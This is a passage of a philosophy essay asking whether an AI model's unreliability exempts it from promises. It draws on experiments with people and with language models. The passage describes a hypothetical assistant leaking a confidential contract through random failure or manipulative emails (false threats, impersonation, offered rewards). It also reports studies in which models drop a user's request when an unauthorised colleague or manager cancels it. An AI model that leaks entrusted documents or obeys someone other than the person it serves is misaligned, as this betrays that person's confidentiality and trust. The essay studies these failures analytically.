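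It also supports the second premise, at least as a description of how people treat promises. Woike and Kanngiesser asked other workers to guess how many promisors had repaid, and paid them for accuracy. In the three cases they tested, the average guesses were between 53% and 59%, while the true figures were between 89% and 98%. People who expect nearly half of all promises to fail still ask for promises and complain when somebody breaks one. In the first study, most of the promisors who repaid and explained why referred to an obligation or to their agreement. The few who did not repay usually mentioned their own interests or their freedom to choose, and they did not say that they had been unable to repay.

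People are not good at predicting which promises will be broken, either. *Promises and lies* examined 62 written promises from an experiment, 36 kept and 26 broken. Observers were more inclined to trust longer promises, but the broken ones were longer on average (18 words against 13, an only weakly significant difference). The broken promises also mentioned money three times as often as the kept ones, which the observers did not seem to notice.

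### Advising a client to break a contract

One study of language models can be compared directly with research on people. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* (Rizner and Krzus, 2025) reports 158,388 decisions by five systems about whether a client should break a contract. In each case, a more profitable deal had come along, and the client could afford to compensate the other party in full. Lawyers call breaking a contract in these circumstances "efficient breach" and disagree about whether it is wrong. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes held that a duty to keep a contract only means that you must pay damages if you don't. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin argues that a deliberate breach wrongs the other party in a way that money can't put right.

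*The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner's short summary under the same title, gives some results by model. With no special role assigned, GPT-5 recommended breach every time, Gemini Pro 71.3% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. All five systems had correctly calculated that breach became profitable at about $2,001, so the differences didn't come from the arithmetic.

The researchers then varied the instructions and the contract:

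- Telling the model to act as the client's attorney raised Claude Opus 4.1's rate of recommending breach by 24.4 percentage points and lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 21.0. GPT-5 stayed at 100%.
- Adding a liquidated-damages clause, which fixes in advance what a party must pay for not performing, raised the rate by 8.9 points on average. The increase was 19.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 18.1 for Claude Opus 4.1.

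In experiments by the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, people also became more willing to break a contract for profit when it contained a damages clause. Rizner suggests that both people and models treat a stated price for breaking a contract as permission to break it. This may not be a mistake. If two companies have agreed that a late delivery costs $5,000, one can reasonably argue that their agreement was to "deliver on time or pay $5,000".

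The study is a working paper from Filevine, a legal technology company where Rizner is a product manager, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested. It also concerns the advice models give, not their own promises. A solicitor who tells a client that the client may break a contract has not broken his own word, and might never do so. The range from 3.9% to 100% reflects differences between models and doesn't show that each one is unreliable. In the baseline condition, GPT-5 always gave the same advice and Claude Opus 4.1 almost always did, like two people who firmly disagree about contracts. The attorney instruction is better evidence for the comparison with people, because it changed a single model's advice while the client's situation stayed the same.

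### Where people and models may differ

The figures don't clearly show that models vary far more than people do, though a critic who accepts all of this could still say so. In the experiments described earlier, models did what they had announced from less than half of the time to about 97% of the time, and people kept their promises between 54% and 98% of the time. The attorney instruction changed one model's advice by 24 points, and leaving out the word "promise" changed repayment by 21 points. These comparisons are crude because the tasks have little in common. Most of the experiments on people also recorded only one decision per person, so they can't show how much any one person varies, which the critic needs to know.

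The parity theorist can also concede that width matters at the extremes. A model as hopeless at a task as Ron is at moving his arm probably wouldn't be obliged to do it. But Ron's problem is his low success rate, and he would be just as hopeless if that rate never changed.

The critic may have a stronger argument in the causes of the variation. Vanberg's students treated their own promisee differently from somebody else's, which is sensible even if the other person was also disappointed. People who keep a dollar they promised to return have a reason, though a bad one. The attorney instruction, by contrast, changed two models' behavior in opposite directions. Either change might be justified, since an attorney might look harder for profit or worry more about the client's reputation, but it is harder to believe that both models were responding to the same consideration. If a model breaks its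 word because somebody wrote "kindly" instead of "please", it doesn't seem to be acting on a reason at all.

The parity theorist's best reply is that a worse reason for breaking a promise doesn't weaken the promise. A man who forgets to collect his daughter from school because a song on the radio distracted him has no better defence than one who stays at work for overtime pay. If anything, we are more inclined to excuse the second man. An agent that could not respond to reasons at all might be unfit to make promises, but occasional lapses caused by irrelevant wording don't show that a model is such an agent, just as being distracted by a song doesn't show that the father is. Still, there is little evidence that people's promise-keeping depends on irrelevant details, so the theorist should rely on this reply rather than claim that people are just as easily swayed.

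Copies raise a different problem. If you need a document delivered and each of two colleagues has a 10% chance of letting you down, you can ask both. Provided that their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1%. Two copies of one model may have the same weakness and fail on the same occasion. If each fails with probability q and the correlation between their failures is ρ, the chance that both fail is

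q² + ρq(1 − q)

With q at 10%, this is 1% when ρ is 0, 5.5% when ρ is 0.5, and 10% when ρ is 1, at which point the second copy adds no protection. A flaw in a widely used model could also cause thousands of broken promises at about the same time, which no forgetful person could do alone.

These are good reasons for a company not to rely on several copies of the same model, but they concern the total risk, not what each promisor owes. If you discovered that your colleague had an identical twin who forgot things in the same circumstances, your colleague would still owe you the delivery. Shared flaws also have an advantage, because engineers who find the flaw in one copy have found it in all of them, whereas you learn little about the rest of the office by testing your colleague.

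Finally, people can learn from breaking a promise. In Woike and Kanngiesser's first study, workers who returned less than the promised or suggested amount reported more negative feelings than those who returned it, and such feelings may make people more careful next time. A model whose weights stay fixed starts each conversation in the same state as the last, unless somebody adds a note about the failure to its context or retrains it. The parity theorist can point to people with severe amnesia, who may not remember tomorrow a promise they broke today. A man with this condition who promises to stay with your child for the next ten minutes ought to stay if he can remember the promise for that long.

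The theorist can add that whether a promise binds does not depend on whether the one who made it can learn from breaking it. A person's first promise binds before he has broken any, and the employee whose contract the assistant leaked already has a complaint, whatever the assistant does later. Whether the assistant can learn matters more when the employee decides whether to trust it with another document.

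## When does unreliability excuse a broken promise, and when does it disqualify the promisor?

If a friend promises to feed your cat and forgets once, you may be annoyed, but you would probably ask her again. If a four-year-old makes the same promise and forgets, the fault is yours for relying on him. The argument from unreliability works only if models are like the child. According to Step 5, an agent that cannot be obligated by its promises cannot be a party to an agreement. For this to apply to the law firm's assistant, its two leaks would have to show that it is not competent to make promises, and not just that it sometimes breaks them.

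### Excusing the act and exempting the agent

In the 1950s, J. L. Austin distinguished excuses from justifications. Someone who misses lunch with you because he was driving a stranger to hospital has a justification, since he did the right thing. If he missed it because he misread his diary, he has an excuse. He accepts that he ought to have been there but denies that he is fully to blame. An excuse of this kind presupposes an obligation, so if the assistant has only an excuse for its two leaks, it was obliged to withhold the contract in those runs too.

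Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) asks when resentment is appropriate. If someone treads on your hand, it may hurt as much whether he was trying to help you or acting out of contempt, but the contempt is what you resent. Pleas such as "He didn't know" and "He was pushed" show that an injury did not express ill will or indifference, but they leave the person answerable for everything else he does. "He's only a child" invites us to see the person as someone to manage or train rather than someone to resent. Strawson calls this the objective attitude. An Open University course describes the first kind of plea as excusing the action and the second as excusing the agent. Philosophers now usually call the second kind an exemption.

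An agent can act from bad motives and still be exempt. Brink and Nelkin (2013), in *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility*, explain this with Gary Watson's distinction between attributability and accountability. An act is attributable to an agent if it reflects the quality of his will, as when he injures somebody out of malice. He is accountable for it only if resentment and blame are also appropriate. If a serious mental illness left him unable to make competent decisions, the injury is still attributable to him, but he is not accountable for it. On R. Jay Wallace's account, an exempt agent cannot grasp moral reasons or cannot govern his behaviour by them, so it would be unfair to hold him to moral demands.

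Strawson remarks that you can talk to and even negotiate with somebody towards whom you take a wholly objective attitude, but you can't reason with him. A parent, for example, can offer a toddler a biscuit for every toy he puts away without supposing that the toddler has given his word. An exempt agent could likewise take part in a deal that relies only on incentives, and Alexa Pan thinks deals with AI systems need nothing more. Step 5 is therefore plausible only for agreements that rely on a party to do its share after the incentive has gone.

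### The capacities a promisor needs

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Fischer and Mark Ravizza make responsibility depend on responsiveness to reasons. Suppose a man promised to collect you from the station and stayed at home to watch television. To find out how responsive he is, we ask what he would have done if he had had more reason to come, for instance if you had been stranded in a snowstorm. Brink and Nelkin adapt the idea and define two extremes:

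- **Strong responsiveness:** whenever there is sufficient reason to do something, the agent recognises the reason and acts on it.
- **Weak responsiveness:** there is at least one situation in which the agent does so.

Fischer and Ravizza take a position between requiring strong responsiveness and requiring only weak responsiveness. Requiring the strong kind would excuse anyone who knowingly did wrong, while even a man who would keep his promises only to people with a particular first name would have the weak kind. Their position has three conditions. The process that leads to the act must be the agent's own. Through it, the agent must recognise reasons, including moral ones, in a regular pattern that other people can understand. And there must be at least some situation in which the process would lead the agent to act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise.

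Brink and Nelkin think that recognising reasons and acting on them matter equally, and they add a condition about circumstances. In their view, blame is fair only if the agent had a fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong, which requires:

- **cognitive competence**, the capacity to tell right from wrong;
- **volitional competence**, the capacity to act on that knowledge;
- **situational control**, meaning that nothing outside the agent, such as a threat, takes away the chance to use these capacities.

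Whether we excuse an agent depends on whether he has the relevant capacities, not on how well he uses them. We excuse people who could not have told right from wrong, but not people who could have and didn't bother. Premise (2) ignores this difference by treating an agent that doesn't reliably keep its promises as one that can't.

Legal theorists have criticised the idea of fair opportunity, which Brink later developed into a book. Morse (2023), in *Criminal Responsibility Reconsidered*, does not see what it adds to competence and control. Husak (2025), in *Is Fair Opportunity a Comprehensive Theory of Responsibility?*, objects that it cannot account for people who do not know they are doing wrong. A model can easily be in a similar position. If the assistant's promise has dropped out of its context, it may send the contract while fully able to weigh reasons and under no threat, and still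 have an excellent excuse. Brink and Nelkin could reply that nobody has a fair opportunity to act on a reason he has no means of discovering. This seems right, but "opportunity" then covers knowledge as well as circumstances, which makes it easier to see why Morse doubts that the word explains anything.

The random draw that decides whether the assistant leaks the contract does not exempt it from responsibility. *How to (dis)solve Nagel's paradox about moral luck and responsibility* defends a fair opportunity account of responsibility against the worry that luck affects everything people do. On this account, responsibility doesn't require total control over one's actions, only the capacity to do the right thing for the right reasons. The use of random sampling doesn't settle whether the assistant has this capacity.

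### Two forgetful friends, an illness and a child

Brink and Nelkin treat exemptions as "comparatively global or standing excuses" rather than as a separate class. They compare excuses by how much they cover, how long they last, and whether the obstacle is inside or outside the agent. A phobia, for example, may last a lifetime but affect only a few choices, while dementia caused by dehydration may affect every choice but last only a day.

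A friend who promised to look after your cat and forgot once still has all the capacities a promisor needs. She has an excuse if she had just heard that her father was ill; otherwise she is mildly to blame. Either way, you can hold her to her next promise.

Another friend forgets everything he promises. Suppose he never opens his diary but turns up on time whenever somebody offers him free concert tickets. He can respond to reasons, but looking after your cat isn't a strong enough reason for him. It would be silly to rely on him, but his record makes him more to blame. If instead a brain injury causes his forgetting, and he misses the concerts too, he is exempt from promises that require him to remember for longer than he can.

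A lecturer with bipolar disorder is severely ill for a few weeks in most years. During an episode, she may be unable to bind herself to anything. Strawson mentions the plea "He wasn't himself", which suspends our ordinary attitudes for a time. Between episodes, she can promise to speak at a conference, and if she falls ill on the day, she has an excuse. If she misses one talk in ten through illness and a colleague misses one in ten by oversleeping, they keep the same share of their promises, but only the colleague owes the organisers an apology for negligence. That share alone therefore can't show whether somebody has an excuse, let alone an exemption.

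Strawson observes that parents cannot treat a small child either as a fully responsible person or simply as something to manage. As the child develops, he writes, "rehearsals insensibly modulate towards true performances". When a five-year-old promises not to hit his sister during lunch, his parents can expect him to keep the promise and tell him off if he doesn't. If he promises to save his pocket money until he is eighteen, they should not hold him to it. The range of promises that can bind him grows gradually as he gets older.

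| Promisor | What is missing | Promises the exemption covers | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend who forgot once | Nothing | None | – |
| Friend who ignores his diary | Nothing | None | – |
| Friend with a brain injury | Lasting memory | Those he can't remember for long enough | Perhaps for life |
| Lecturer with bipolar disorder | Competence during episodes | Those she makes while ill | Some weeks a year |
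| Child of five | Foresight and much self-control | Most, but fewer each year | Childhood |
| Chatbot with no memory between conversations | Any record of the promise | Those about later conversations | Until somebody adds a memory |

Exemption can therefore be partial, covering only the promises that require the missing capacity. The chatbot in the last row cannot promise to ask about your exam next week, but its lack of memory doesn't prevent it from promising not to reveal the ending of a film during the present conversation. Step 4 would support the conclusion that a model cannot be a party to any agreement only if the model lacked a capacity that every promise requires, and unreliability at one task is not evidence of that.

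### Telling reasons from noise

We can better judge whether an erratic promisor has an excuse or an exemption by asking whether its failures follow reasons, whether it recognises when it has broken a promise, whether it tries to repair the damage, and whether it promises more carefully afterwards.

The law firm's engineers could test whether the assistant responds to reasons by running two altered versions of the saved conversation. The first adds that the employee would lose her job if the assistant leaked. The second only changes the stranger's greeting from "Hello" to "Good morning". Suppose the leak rate falls from 2% to 0.1% in the first version and stays at 2% in the second. The assistant then responds to reasons, though imperfectly, like a person who takes more care when more depends on it. A hundred runs of each version would be too few to show this, because the engineers would expect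 about two leaks at the 2% rate and none or one at the 0.1% rate. With 5,000 runs of each, they would expect about 100 and 5.

If neither change makes a difference, the remaining leaks look more like muscle spasms, which excuse a broken promise. The worst result for the assistant would be a leak rate that doesn't depend on the employee's job but jumps to 40% when the stranger writes "Good morning". An agent like that isn't weighing anything we could recognise as a reason, so we should exempt it from promises of secrecy.

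Failing for *bad* reasons does not help to exempt an agent, since ordinary wrongdoers fail that way too. Good reasons may also make a model's failures rarer. In Shi and colleagues' games, models that could gain by departing from their announcements did so much less often when the group would lose by it. If the harm to the group explains the difference, this is a reason to hold models to their word. But the cases with and without that harm mostly came from different games, so other differences between the games may explain it.

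### Apologising and then cooperating

Someone who recognises that he has committed a breach apologises for it, rather than apologising whenever something goes badly. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested when models apologise and what they do next. They used the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the standard version, two cooperators received 2 penalty points each and two defectors received 6 each. If only one player defected, the defector received none and the other player received 10.

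Two copies of the same model read what each had supposedly done in the round just finished. Each copy decided whether to apologise, wrote a message of up to 30 words if it did, and picked a reason for its decision from a list. After reading the other copy's decision and any message, it chose whether to cooperate in the next round. The researchers collected 8,640 records of these exchanges from four models. In most of them, the copies also read a note about who had defected and who had apologised in the round before.

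The table compares how often a model apologised after defecting against a cooperator with how often it apologised when it had been the cooperator. It also shows how often the model cooperated after apologising for defecting against a cooperator.

| Model | Extra apologies when it was the defector, in percentage points (with the note) | Cooperated after apologising for its defection |
|---|---|---|
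| GPT-5.5 | 95 | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 73% |
| Mistral Large 3 | −11 | 48% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost always apologised when they had defected and rarely when they were the victim. Mistral apologised slightly more often as the victim. An apology can be appropriate even from someone who is not at fault. Brink and Nelkin mention Bernard Williams's example of a truck driver who kills a child through no fault of his own and rightly feels a regret that bystanders do not share. But Mistral sent the same message, "I regret my choice and aim to rebuild trust for future cooperation," in a game where it had defected and in another where it was the victim. A player who cooperated and lost 10 points has no breach to regret, so the message looks like a stock response to a bad result.

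Claude's apologies were less regular but not random. Like people, it apologised less often when the other copy had not apologised before. After defecting against a cooperator, it apologised in about 70% of games if, according to the note, both copies had apologised last time, and in 23% if only it had done so.

An apology from Claude was a fairly good sign that it would cooperate next. After defecting against a cooperator, it cooperated in 73% of the games in which it apologised and 41% of those in which it did not. Mistral was less likely to cooperate after apologising when both copies had defected. It then cooperated 49% of the time, compared with 94% when it hadn't apologised.

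In a second experiment, Ufeoshi and colleagues allowed a model that apologised to take over some of the other player's penalty points, which might indicate that the apology was sincere. GPT-5.5 took points in 29 of the 30 games in which it had defected against a cooperator, and cooperated afterwards in all 29. Mistral took points in all 30 such games but cooperated afterwards in only 18. When Mistral had been the victim, it apologised in all 30 games, took no points and then always defected. Taking points was a weak test of sincerity, though, because the experiment ended after the next choice and nothing further depended on the points.

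Some of the failures may have been misunderstandings. The two choices were called Option A and Option B, and A was defection. In several messages, Claude suggested that both players "cooperate" by choosing A, and in at least two of those games it then chose A, as it had proposed. If it had confused the options, it has an excuse of the "He hadn't realised" kind.

The researchers assigned the first-round moves, so a model that apologised for defecting had only read about the defection, and the results should not be read as a record of broken promises. The models also chose when to apologise, so the apologies may not have caused the cooperation that followed. GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised so regularly after defecting that there were almost no defections without an apology to compare. Still, the four models differed enough to count against exempting either all language models or none. GPT-5.5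 recognised a breach and made up for it about as well as one could ask of a person in this game, while Mistral did badly.

### Promising more carefully

There is less evidence on whether models promise more carefully after a failure, as a man does when he has missed three lunches and now says "I'll come if I can." The closest evidence comes from Tang and colleagues' experiment. Adding a few facts about what the assistant could do nearly halved the failures of models without tools. These models could adjust their promises when told their limits, but the experiment does not show that they learn those limits from breaking promises.

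In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) treats the capacity for self-correction, which he calls "meta-reflection", as the mark of an accountable agent. A constraint is anything about a system that makes a task harder for it, such as a short memory, hunger or misleading information. A system does as well as it can if it uses the best strategy available under its constraints. It has a meta-reflective capacity towards a goal if it still does as well as it can after somebody changes those constraints. For example, a chess program that looks five moves ahead may use the best rule of thumb for that depth. If its owner lets it look fifty moves ahead and it keeps the old rule, it lacks the capacity. A student who normally needs an hour for a test has the capacity if she finds a quicker method when given only 45 minutes.

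For Fleig-Goldstein, this capacity is necessary and sufficient for a "normative commitment", by which he means a lasting attachment to a norm and not an undertaking given to anyone. Such commitments come in degrees. If F(A) is the set of constraints under which agent A stops doing its best for the goal, then A is more strongly committed than B when

F(A) ⊊ F(B)

that is, when everything that defeats A also defeats B, and something else defeats B as well. A vegan who would eat meat only if she were starving is more committed than one who would eat it if he were starving or to avoid offending a host. Often there is no answer. If one assistant leaks secrets only in very long conversations and another only when people flatter it, neither set contains the other, and we can't call either assistant more committed to secrecy.

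Fleig-Goldstein holds that an agent is accountable if its commitment is strong enough, which depends on what defeats the commitment. He imagines a driver who misses a change in the speed limit. If another car was overtaking dangerously and took all her attention, the lapse is excusable. If she was upset about work, it is forgivable, and she deserves a ticket but can keep her licence. If she was drunk, and it happens twice more, her competence is in doubt and she should lose her licence. He suggests that the difference mainly depends on whether the agent can improve. A limit is excusable if the agent cannot reasonably be expected to overcome it, and forgivable if the agent can be expected to. It undermines competence if it prevents the agent from improving enough.

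An advantage of the proposal is that we can test for the capacity without first settling whether a model has beliefs or intentions. According to Fleig-Goldstein, GPT-3 would often apologise and agree when a user told it that 3 + 3 was 7, whereas GPT-4 kept to the right answer. He counts this as a limited but genuine commitment to the norms of arithmetic. His example of failure is an image generator that draws an elephant when the user asks for a room without one, apologises when the user complains, and draws another elephant. One wrong picture proves little, but a system that fails in the same way after every correction has not recognised its error in any useful sense, even if it apologises.

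### Objections to self-correction as a test

Some systems correct themselves, yet nobody would hold them responsible. Examples are a stream that flows around a fallen tree and a hypothetical smart toaster that orders more bread when it runs out. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that such systems have very weak commitments but denies that this makes them responsible. His reply is consistent, but it depends mostly on how strong a commitment must be for responsibility. He thinks people must set that threshold for practical purposes, as they do with the driving age.

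His rule about improvement also gives an unclear answer about the law firm's assistant, which cannot change its own weights or temperature. If it leaks in 2% of runs because of them, it cannot reasonably overcome that limit, which would make the leaks excusable. But the same limit may prevent it from improving enough, which would undermine its competence. Which description fits depends on how much reliability the job requires. Fleig-Goldstein makes a similar point about a model that is right 99% of the time and makes things up the rest of the time. Nobody would tolerate a pocket calculator with that record, but the model may be good enough for some jobs. An assistant that keeps its word 98% of the time might then be competent to promise a summary by Friday but not secrecy about a merger.

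A more serious difficulty is that Fleig-Goldstein leaves no room for agents who are competent but beyond reform. If someone persistently fails to correct himself, Fleig-Goldstein takes this as a sign that he lacks the capacity to do so, and concludes that other people may exclude him but should not blame him. Consider a con man who has cheated pensioners for thirty years and laughs when they complain. He knows what a promise is, because his living depends on other people's trust in promises, and he keeps his word to his accomplices. It would be wrong to treat his thirtieth year of fraud as evidence that he isn't accountable. Brink and Nelkin's distinction between having a capacity and using it fits his case better. Fleig-Goldstein's account needs to be extended to such people, as he invites others to do.

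Self-correction may therefore be good evidence of accountability without being necessary for it. This evidence is valuable for a model because we know so little else about what it can do. If the assistant leaks a contract, learns of the leak from the employee, and from then on checks every attachment against a list of its promises, we have strong grounds for holding it to the next promise. If it doesn't start checking, we have to find out whether it couldn't or just didn't, and we can't determine that from its record of failures, as the con man shows.

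### Who answers for a chatbot's promise?

When a model is exempt from a promise, the person it was made to may have nobody to complain to. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when we would normally hold somebody to account but nobody is a suitable candidate. Guido Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that promises create a special kind of gap because they create obligations to particular people. A whole community can hold a drunk driver to account, but if I promise to mow your lawn and don't, you have a complaint that your neighbours lack.

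Philosophers such as Philip Nickel, Mitchell Green and Jan Michel treat the chatbot as a mouthpiece through which the company or the engineers make the promise. Löhr agrees that this works for simple transactions. If you order chocolate through Amazon's assistant Alexa and receive socks, Amazon owes you an apology. But he imagines a future Alexa that keeps learning in its owner's home. It promises to buy you a new product as soon as the product goes on sale, then fails to do so. Amazon's technicians find nothing wrong and explain that the device still makes mistakes while it learns. Amazon sold a device that works as advertised and never agreed to buy you anything, so Löhr concludes that the promise was not Amazon's. It also seems odd to hold the device responsible, but he would rather broaden our idea of responsibility than deny that such a device speaks.

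The gap might instead be a reason to think that nobody made a promise. When an actor playing a lover promises to return by spring, the audience understands the words, but no one is obliged to return. Some philosophers think of conversations with chatbots as similar make-believe. Löhr replies that we cannot make sense of what a chatbot does without describing it as promising and asserting, but we need such descriptions to follow the play too. The better answer is that the audience doesn't make plans based on the actor's promise, whereas the employee handed over a real contract because of the assistant's.

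In their work on whether chatbots can make assertions, Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argue that sanctions for false assertions require that losing credibility is bad for the speaker. They argue that nothing was good or bad for the two early chatbots they discuss, because these had no interests. The same could apply to broken promises. If blame must be bad for whoever is blamed, models without interests are exempt from it, however reliable they are. But blame has other uses. The employee may want an explanation, help in getting the file back, and some assurance that it won't happen again. An assistant can provide these, or fail to, whether or not blame is bad for it.

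Löhr's case also depends on a device that changes after the company has sold it. The law firm's assistant does not change, and the engineers know roughly how often it leaks, even if they can't predict which email will include the contract. If the firm lets an employee believe that the assistant can keep a secret, the employee has a complaint against the firm for that, even if the assistant is exempt and the firm itself never made the promise.

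## Does it matter that someone else made the model break its word?

A stranger who wants the law firm's contract can write an email designed to make the assistant send the file, instead of hoping for one of the two leaks in a hundred. People also break promises because someone else got them to, and how much we blame them depends on what that other person did.

### Robbed, fooled, drugged or bribed

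Suppose a courier has promised to give your parcel only to you, but a robber points a gun at her and she hands it to him. She could have refused, so "ought implies can" does not release her from the promise. Still, nobody would blame her, because the danger to her life outweighs what she owes you. We would blame her if he had only threatened to leave her a bad review, because that harm is too small to outweigh the promise.

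If a thief instead shows her an excellent forgery of your passport, she believes she is keeping her promise. She has still failed to do what she owed you, but she has an excuse if she took reasonable care. She would have a much weaker excuse if he had merely said he was your brother.

Or somebody might drug her coffee, so that in a daze she gives the parcel to the first person who asks. She has not weighed any reasons or believed anything false. She cannot guard a parcel while the drug lasts, so on Vranas's principle her obligation lapses, as Walter's did after his car accident, and she is not to blame.

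Finally, a rival firm offers her £500 for the parcel, and she takes the money. Ordinary temptation like this doesn't change her obligation, and she is fully to blame, although the rival is to blame too.

Adversarial prompting can arguably be compared to any of these. An email may threaten that people will get hurt unless the file arrives by noon, which resembles duress. But such threats are usually false, and then the assistant has been deceived. It is also deceived when the stranger poses as the employee's lawyer. The assistant is often easier to deceive than the courier because it has only the text in its context to go on. An email that offers the assistant a glowing review in return for the file resembles a bribe, if a model can want such a thing. The closest comparison to the drug is wording that may affect the model far more than any reason it gives would explain, such as a greeting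 that raises the leak rate from 2% to 40%.

Adversarial prompting succeeds against current models. *Loyal Agents* (2026) and Li and Shi's *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) both treat giving way to an opposing party as a failure of loyalty to the person the agent acts for.

The firm's engineers could find out which comparison fits a particular email. Suppose the email raises the leak rate from 2% to 60%. If the rate falls back to 2% when they give the assistant proof that the stranger is not a lawyer, he had deceived the assistant. If it falls only when they delete the offer of a review, he had bribed the assistant. If neither change lowers the rate but a plain paraphrase of the email does, the wording caused the increase.

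The result affects whether "ought implies can" applies. On Jaster's definition, a change of mind doesn't count against an ability, so an assistant that gave in to a bribe could have kept its promise. But if the email's wording left the assistant unable to form the intention to keep its promise, it had lost the ability for as long as the email was in its context. The assistant would then be excused for the leak, and the leak would not be evidence about its other conversations.

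### When the promisee is behind it

It also matters who applied the pressure. Philosophers have mostly discussed pressure to *make* promises. In *Duress, Deception, and the Validity of a Promise*, Owens (2007) calls a promise invalid if breaking it would not wrong the promisee. He compares two explanations of why duress and deception make promises invalid. On the "fault" account, the promise is invalid because the promisee acted wrongly in getting it that way. On the "injury" account, it is invalid because the promisee wronged the promisor in doing so. Suppose a man persuades you to promise to lend him money by revealing a secret he had sworn to keep for a friend. He has wronged the friend but perhaps not you, in which case your promise would be invalid on the fault account but valid on the injury account.

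Both accounts look at what the promisee did. Saprai (2019), in *Promising Under Duress*, likewise describes the dominant view that a coerced promise gives the coercer no right to performance. Section 1689 of the California Civil Code also lets you cancel a contract if you agreed to it because of threats or fraud by the other party, or by someone acting with that party's connivance. In the document case, the employee got the assistant's promise by asking for it, and the pressure came later from someone else, so nothing was wrong with the promise when the assistant made it.

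Sometimes the promisee causes the breach. If you hire a painter and then lock him out, you can't complain that the house is unpainted. Lawyers call this the prevention doctrine. Under the New Mexico jury instruction in NMOneSource's *Prevention; excuse for nonperformance*, the party who prevented the performance cannot take advantage of its absence, and the other party no longer has to perform. English courts reach a similar result by presuming that a contract does not let a party benefit from its own wrong. According to Keating Chambers' *The Prevention Principle* (2019), clear terms can override this presumption, and building contracts usually avoid the problem by giving the builder more time when the client causes a delay.

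Responsibility for a failure can also be divided. The UNIDROIT (2016) principles, a model set of rules for international contracts, prevent a party from relying on the other's non-performance only "to the extent that" the first party caused it. If a builder finishes ten days late and the client's late drawings account for six of those days, the client can still complain about the other four. A party also can't excuse its failure just by showing that the other side behaved badly. *Chancery Rejects Prevention Doctrine Argument in Breach of Contract Analysis* (Delaware Litigation, 2026) summarises a July 2026 Delaware case in which a company that had not performed its side of a contract blamed the other party's failures. The court found that none of the facts the company alleged justified its non-performance.

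Suppose the employee, curious about how well the assistant keeps secrets, poses as a stranger and tricks it into sending her the contract. She cannot reasonably complain that it broke its promise. But tricking the assistant differs from locking a painter out, because the assistant could still have declined. The New Mexico instruction needs rewording when one party only hindered the other, which is probably all her trick did. Even without a complaint, she has good reason not to trust the assistant with another contract if a simple lie was enough to get this one.

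### When a stranger is behind it

The prevention doctrine does not help the assistant against an employee who had nothing to do with the stranger's email. She did her part, and the stranger's wrongdoing doesn't reduce what the assistant owed her. It may reduce the assistant's blame, depending on how convincing the trick was.

Being deceived is a weaker excuse here than in most cases of fraud, because the model promised to keep the contract from strangers. The employee asked for that promise because somebody might try to get the contract, and people who try sometimes lie. A plumber who misses an appointment because a con man sent him to the wrong address never promised to guard against con men. The model is more like a bank guard who lets a well-dressed thief into the vault and so fails at the very thing he undertook to do.

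An excuse would also give the assistant only limited protection. UNIDROIT's *Chapter 7* explains that when the law excuses a party's failure to perform, the other party can't claim damages but can usually still end the contract. Similarly, the employee can accept that a clever fraud deceived the assistant and still stop giving it documents.

### When somebody says the promise is off

A person who wants the assistant to drop a promise may not need to trick it, because he can tell it that the promise no longer applies. If the employee says this, it is true, because a promisee can release the promisor. A colleague can't release the assistant unless the employee authorised him to decide. If he lacks that authority, the assistant still owes her what it promised, even if it believes him.

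Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, tested whether models recognise the difference. In a simulated office chat, an employee asks a shared assistant to do something once a condition is met, such as ordering twelve monitor arms when the supplier's quote arrives. The transcript already contains the assistant's promise, worded the same way in every version. Somebody then cancels the request, and the condition is met either one or twenty steps later. The researchers varied who cancelled (the employee, a colleague she had named to decide, another colleague, her manager or an automated program), how they cancelled, and whether the assistant's instructions included a policy on cancellations. They used 360 of the resulting 1,440 episodes to develop the test and the other 1,080 for the results.

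A model could forget the promise, so the experiment also included episodes in which nobody cancelled anything. The table shows how often each model dropped the promise in those episodes. It also shows how often each model dropped the promise without asking the employee after someone with no authority said or hinted that the request was off.

| Model | Nobody cancelled, no policy | Someone without authority cancelled, no policy | Someone without authority cancelled, written policy |
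|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8% | 18% | 13% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 8% | 19% | 5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 28% | 1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31% | 64% | 21% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36% | 58% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 61% | 56% |

Llama dropped about as many promises when nobody had cancelled them, so it was mostly forgetting them rather than obeying the wrong person. GPT-6.1 Sol's 17% comes entirely from one badly designed task. The employee asked the model to post an announcement but didn't supply the text. The model asked her for it, and the script never provided it. Without that task, the figures in the model's row are 0%, 27% and 0%.

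The 28% for GPT-6.1 Sol is an average of very different cases. When a colleague only hinted that the request was off, GPT-6.1 Sol checked with the employee 92% of the time. When a colleague plainly told it not to go ahead, it dropped the promise in 83% of runs, and Qwen3.8-27B did so in 89%. When the employee's manager told them not to go ahead, they dropped the promise in 100% and 97% of runs, respectively.

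The manager's case is harder to judge, and Wei and colleagues don't score it when there is no policy. A manager may be entitled to forbid the purchase of twelve monitor arms, which would be a good reason not to order them. But forbidding the purchase is different from releasing the assistant from its promise to make it. The employee is still waiting for them, and the assistant owes her at least a message.

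Under the one-paragraph written policy, only the person who made a request, or someone she had named, could cancel it. A manager had no automatic right to, and the assistant was supposed to check with her if anybody else tried. With this policy in its instructions, GPT-6.1 Sol almost stopped dropping promises on the wrong person's word, even though the last column also counts managers. Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Luna also improved greatly. This makes it hard to argue that these models *couldn't* have kept the promises they dropped, since they were able to send the one message needed to ask the employee.

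Without the policy, the models have a weak excuse, which is that nobody had told them how the office handled cancellations. It is weak because a person who promises to pick up your prescription doesn't need a written policy to know that your neighbour can't cancel the promise. Telling the models in one sentence that a promise belongs to the person who received it lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's rate from 28% to 7% and Qwen3.8-27B's from 64% to 37%, but barely changed GPT-6 Luna's.

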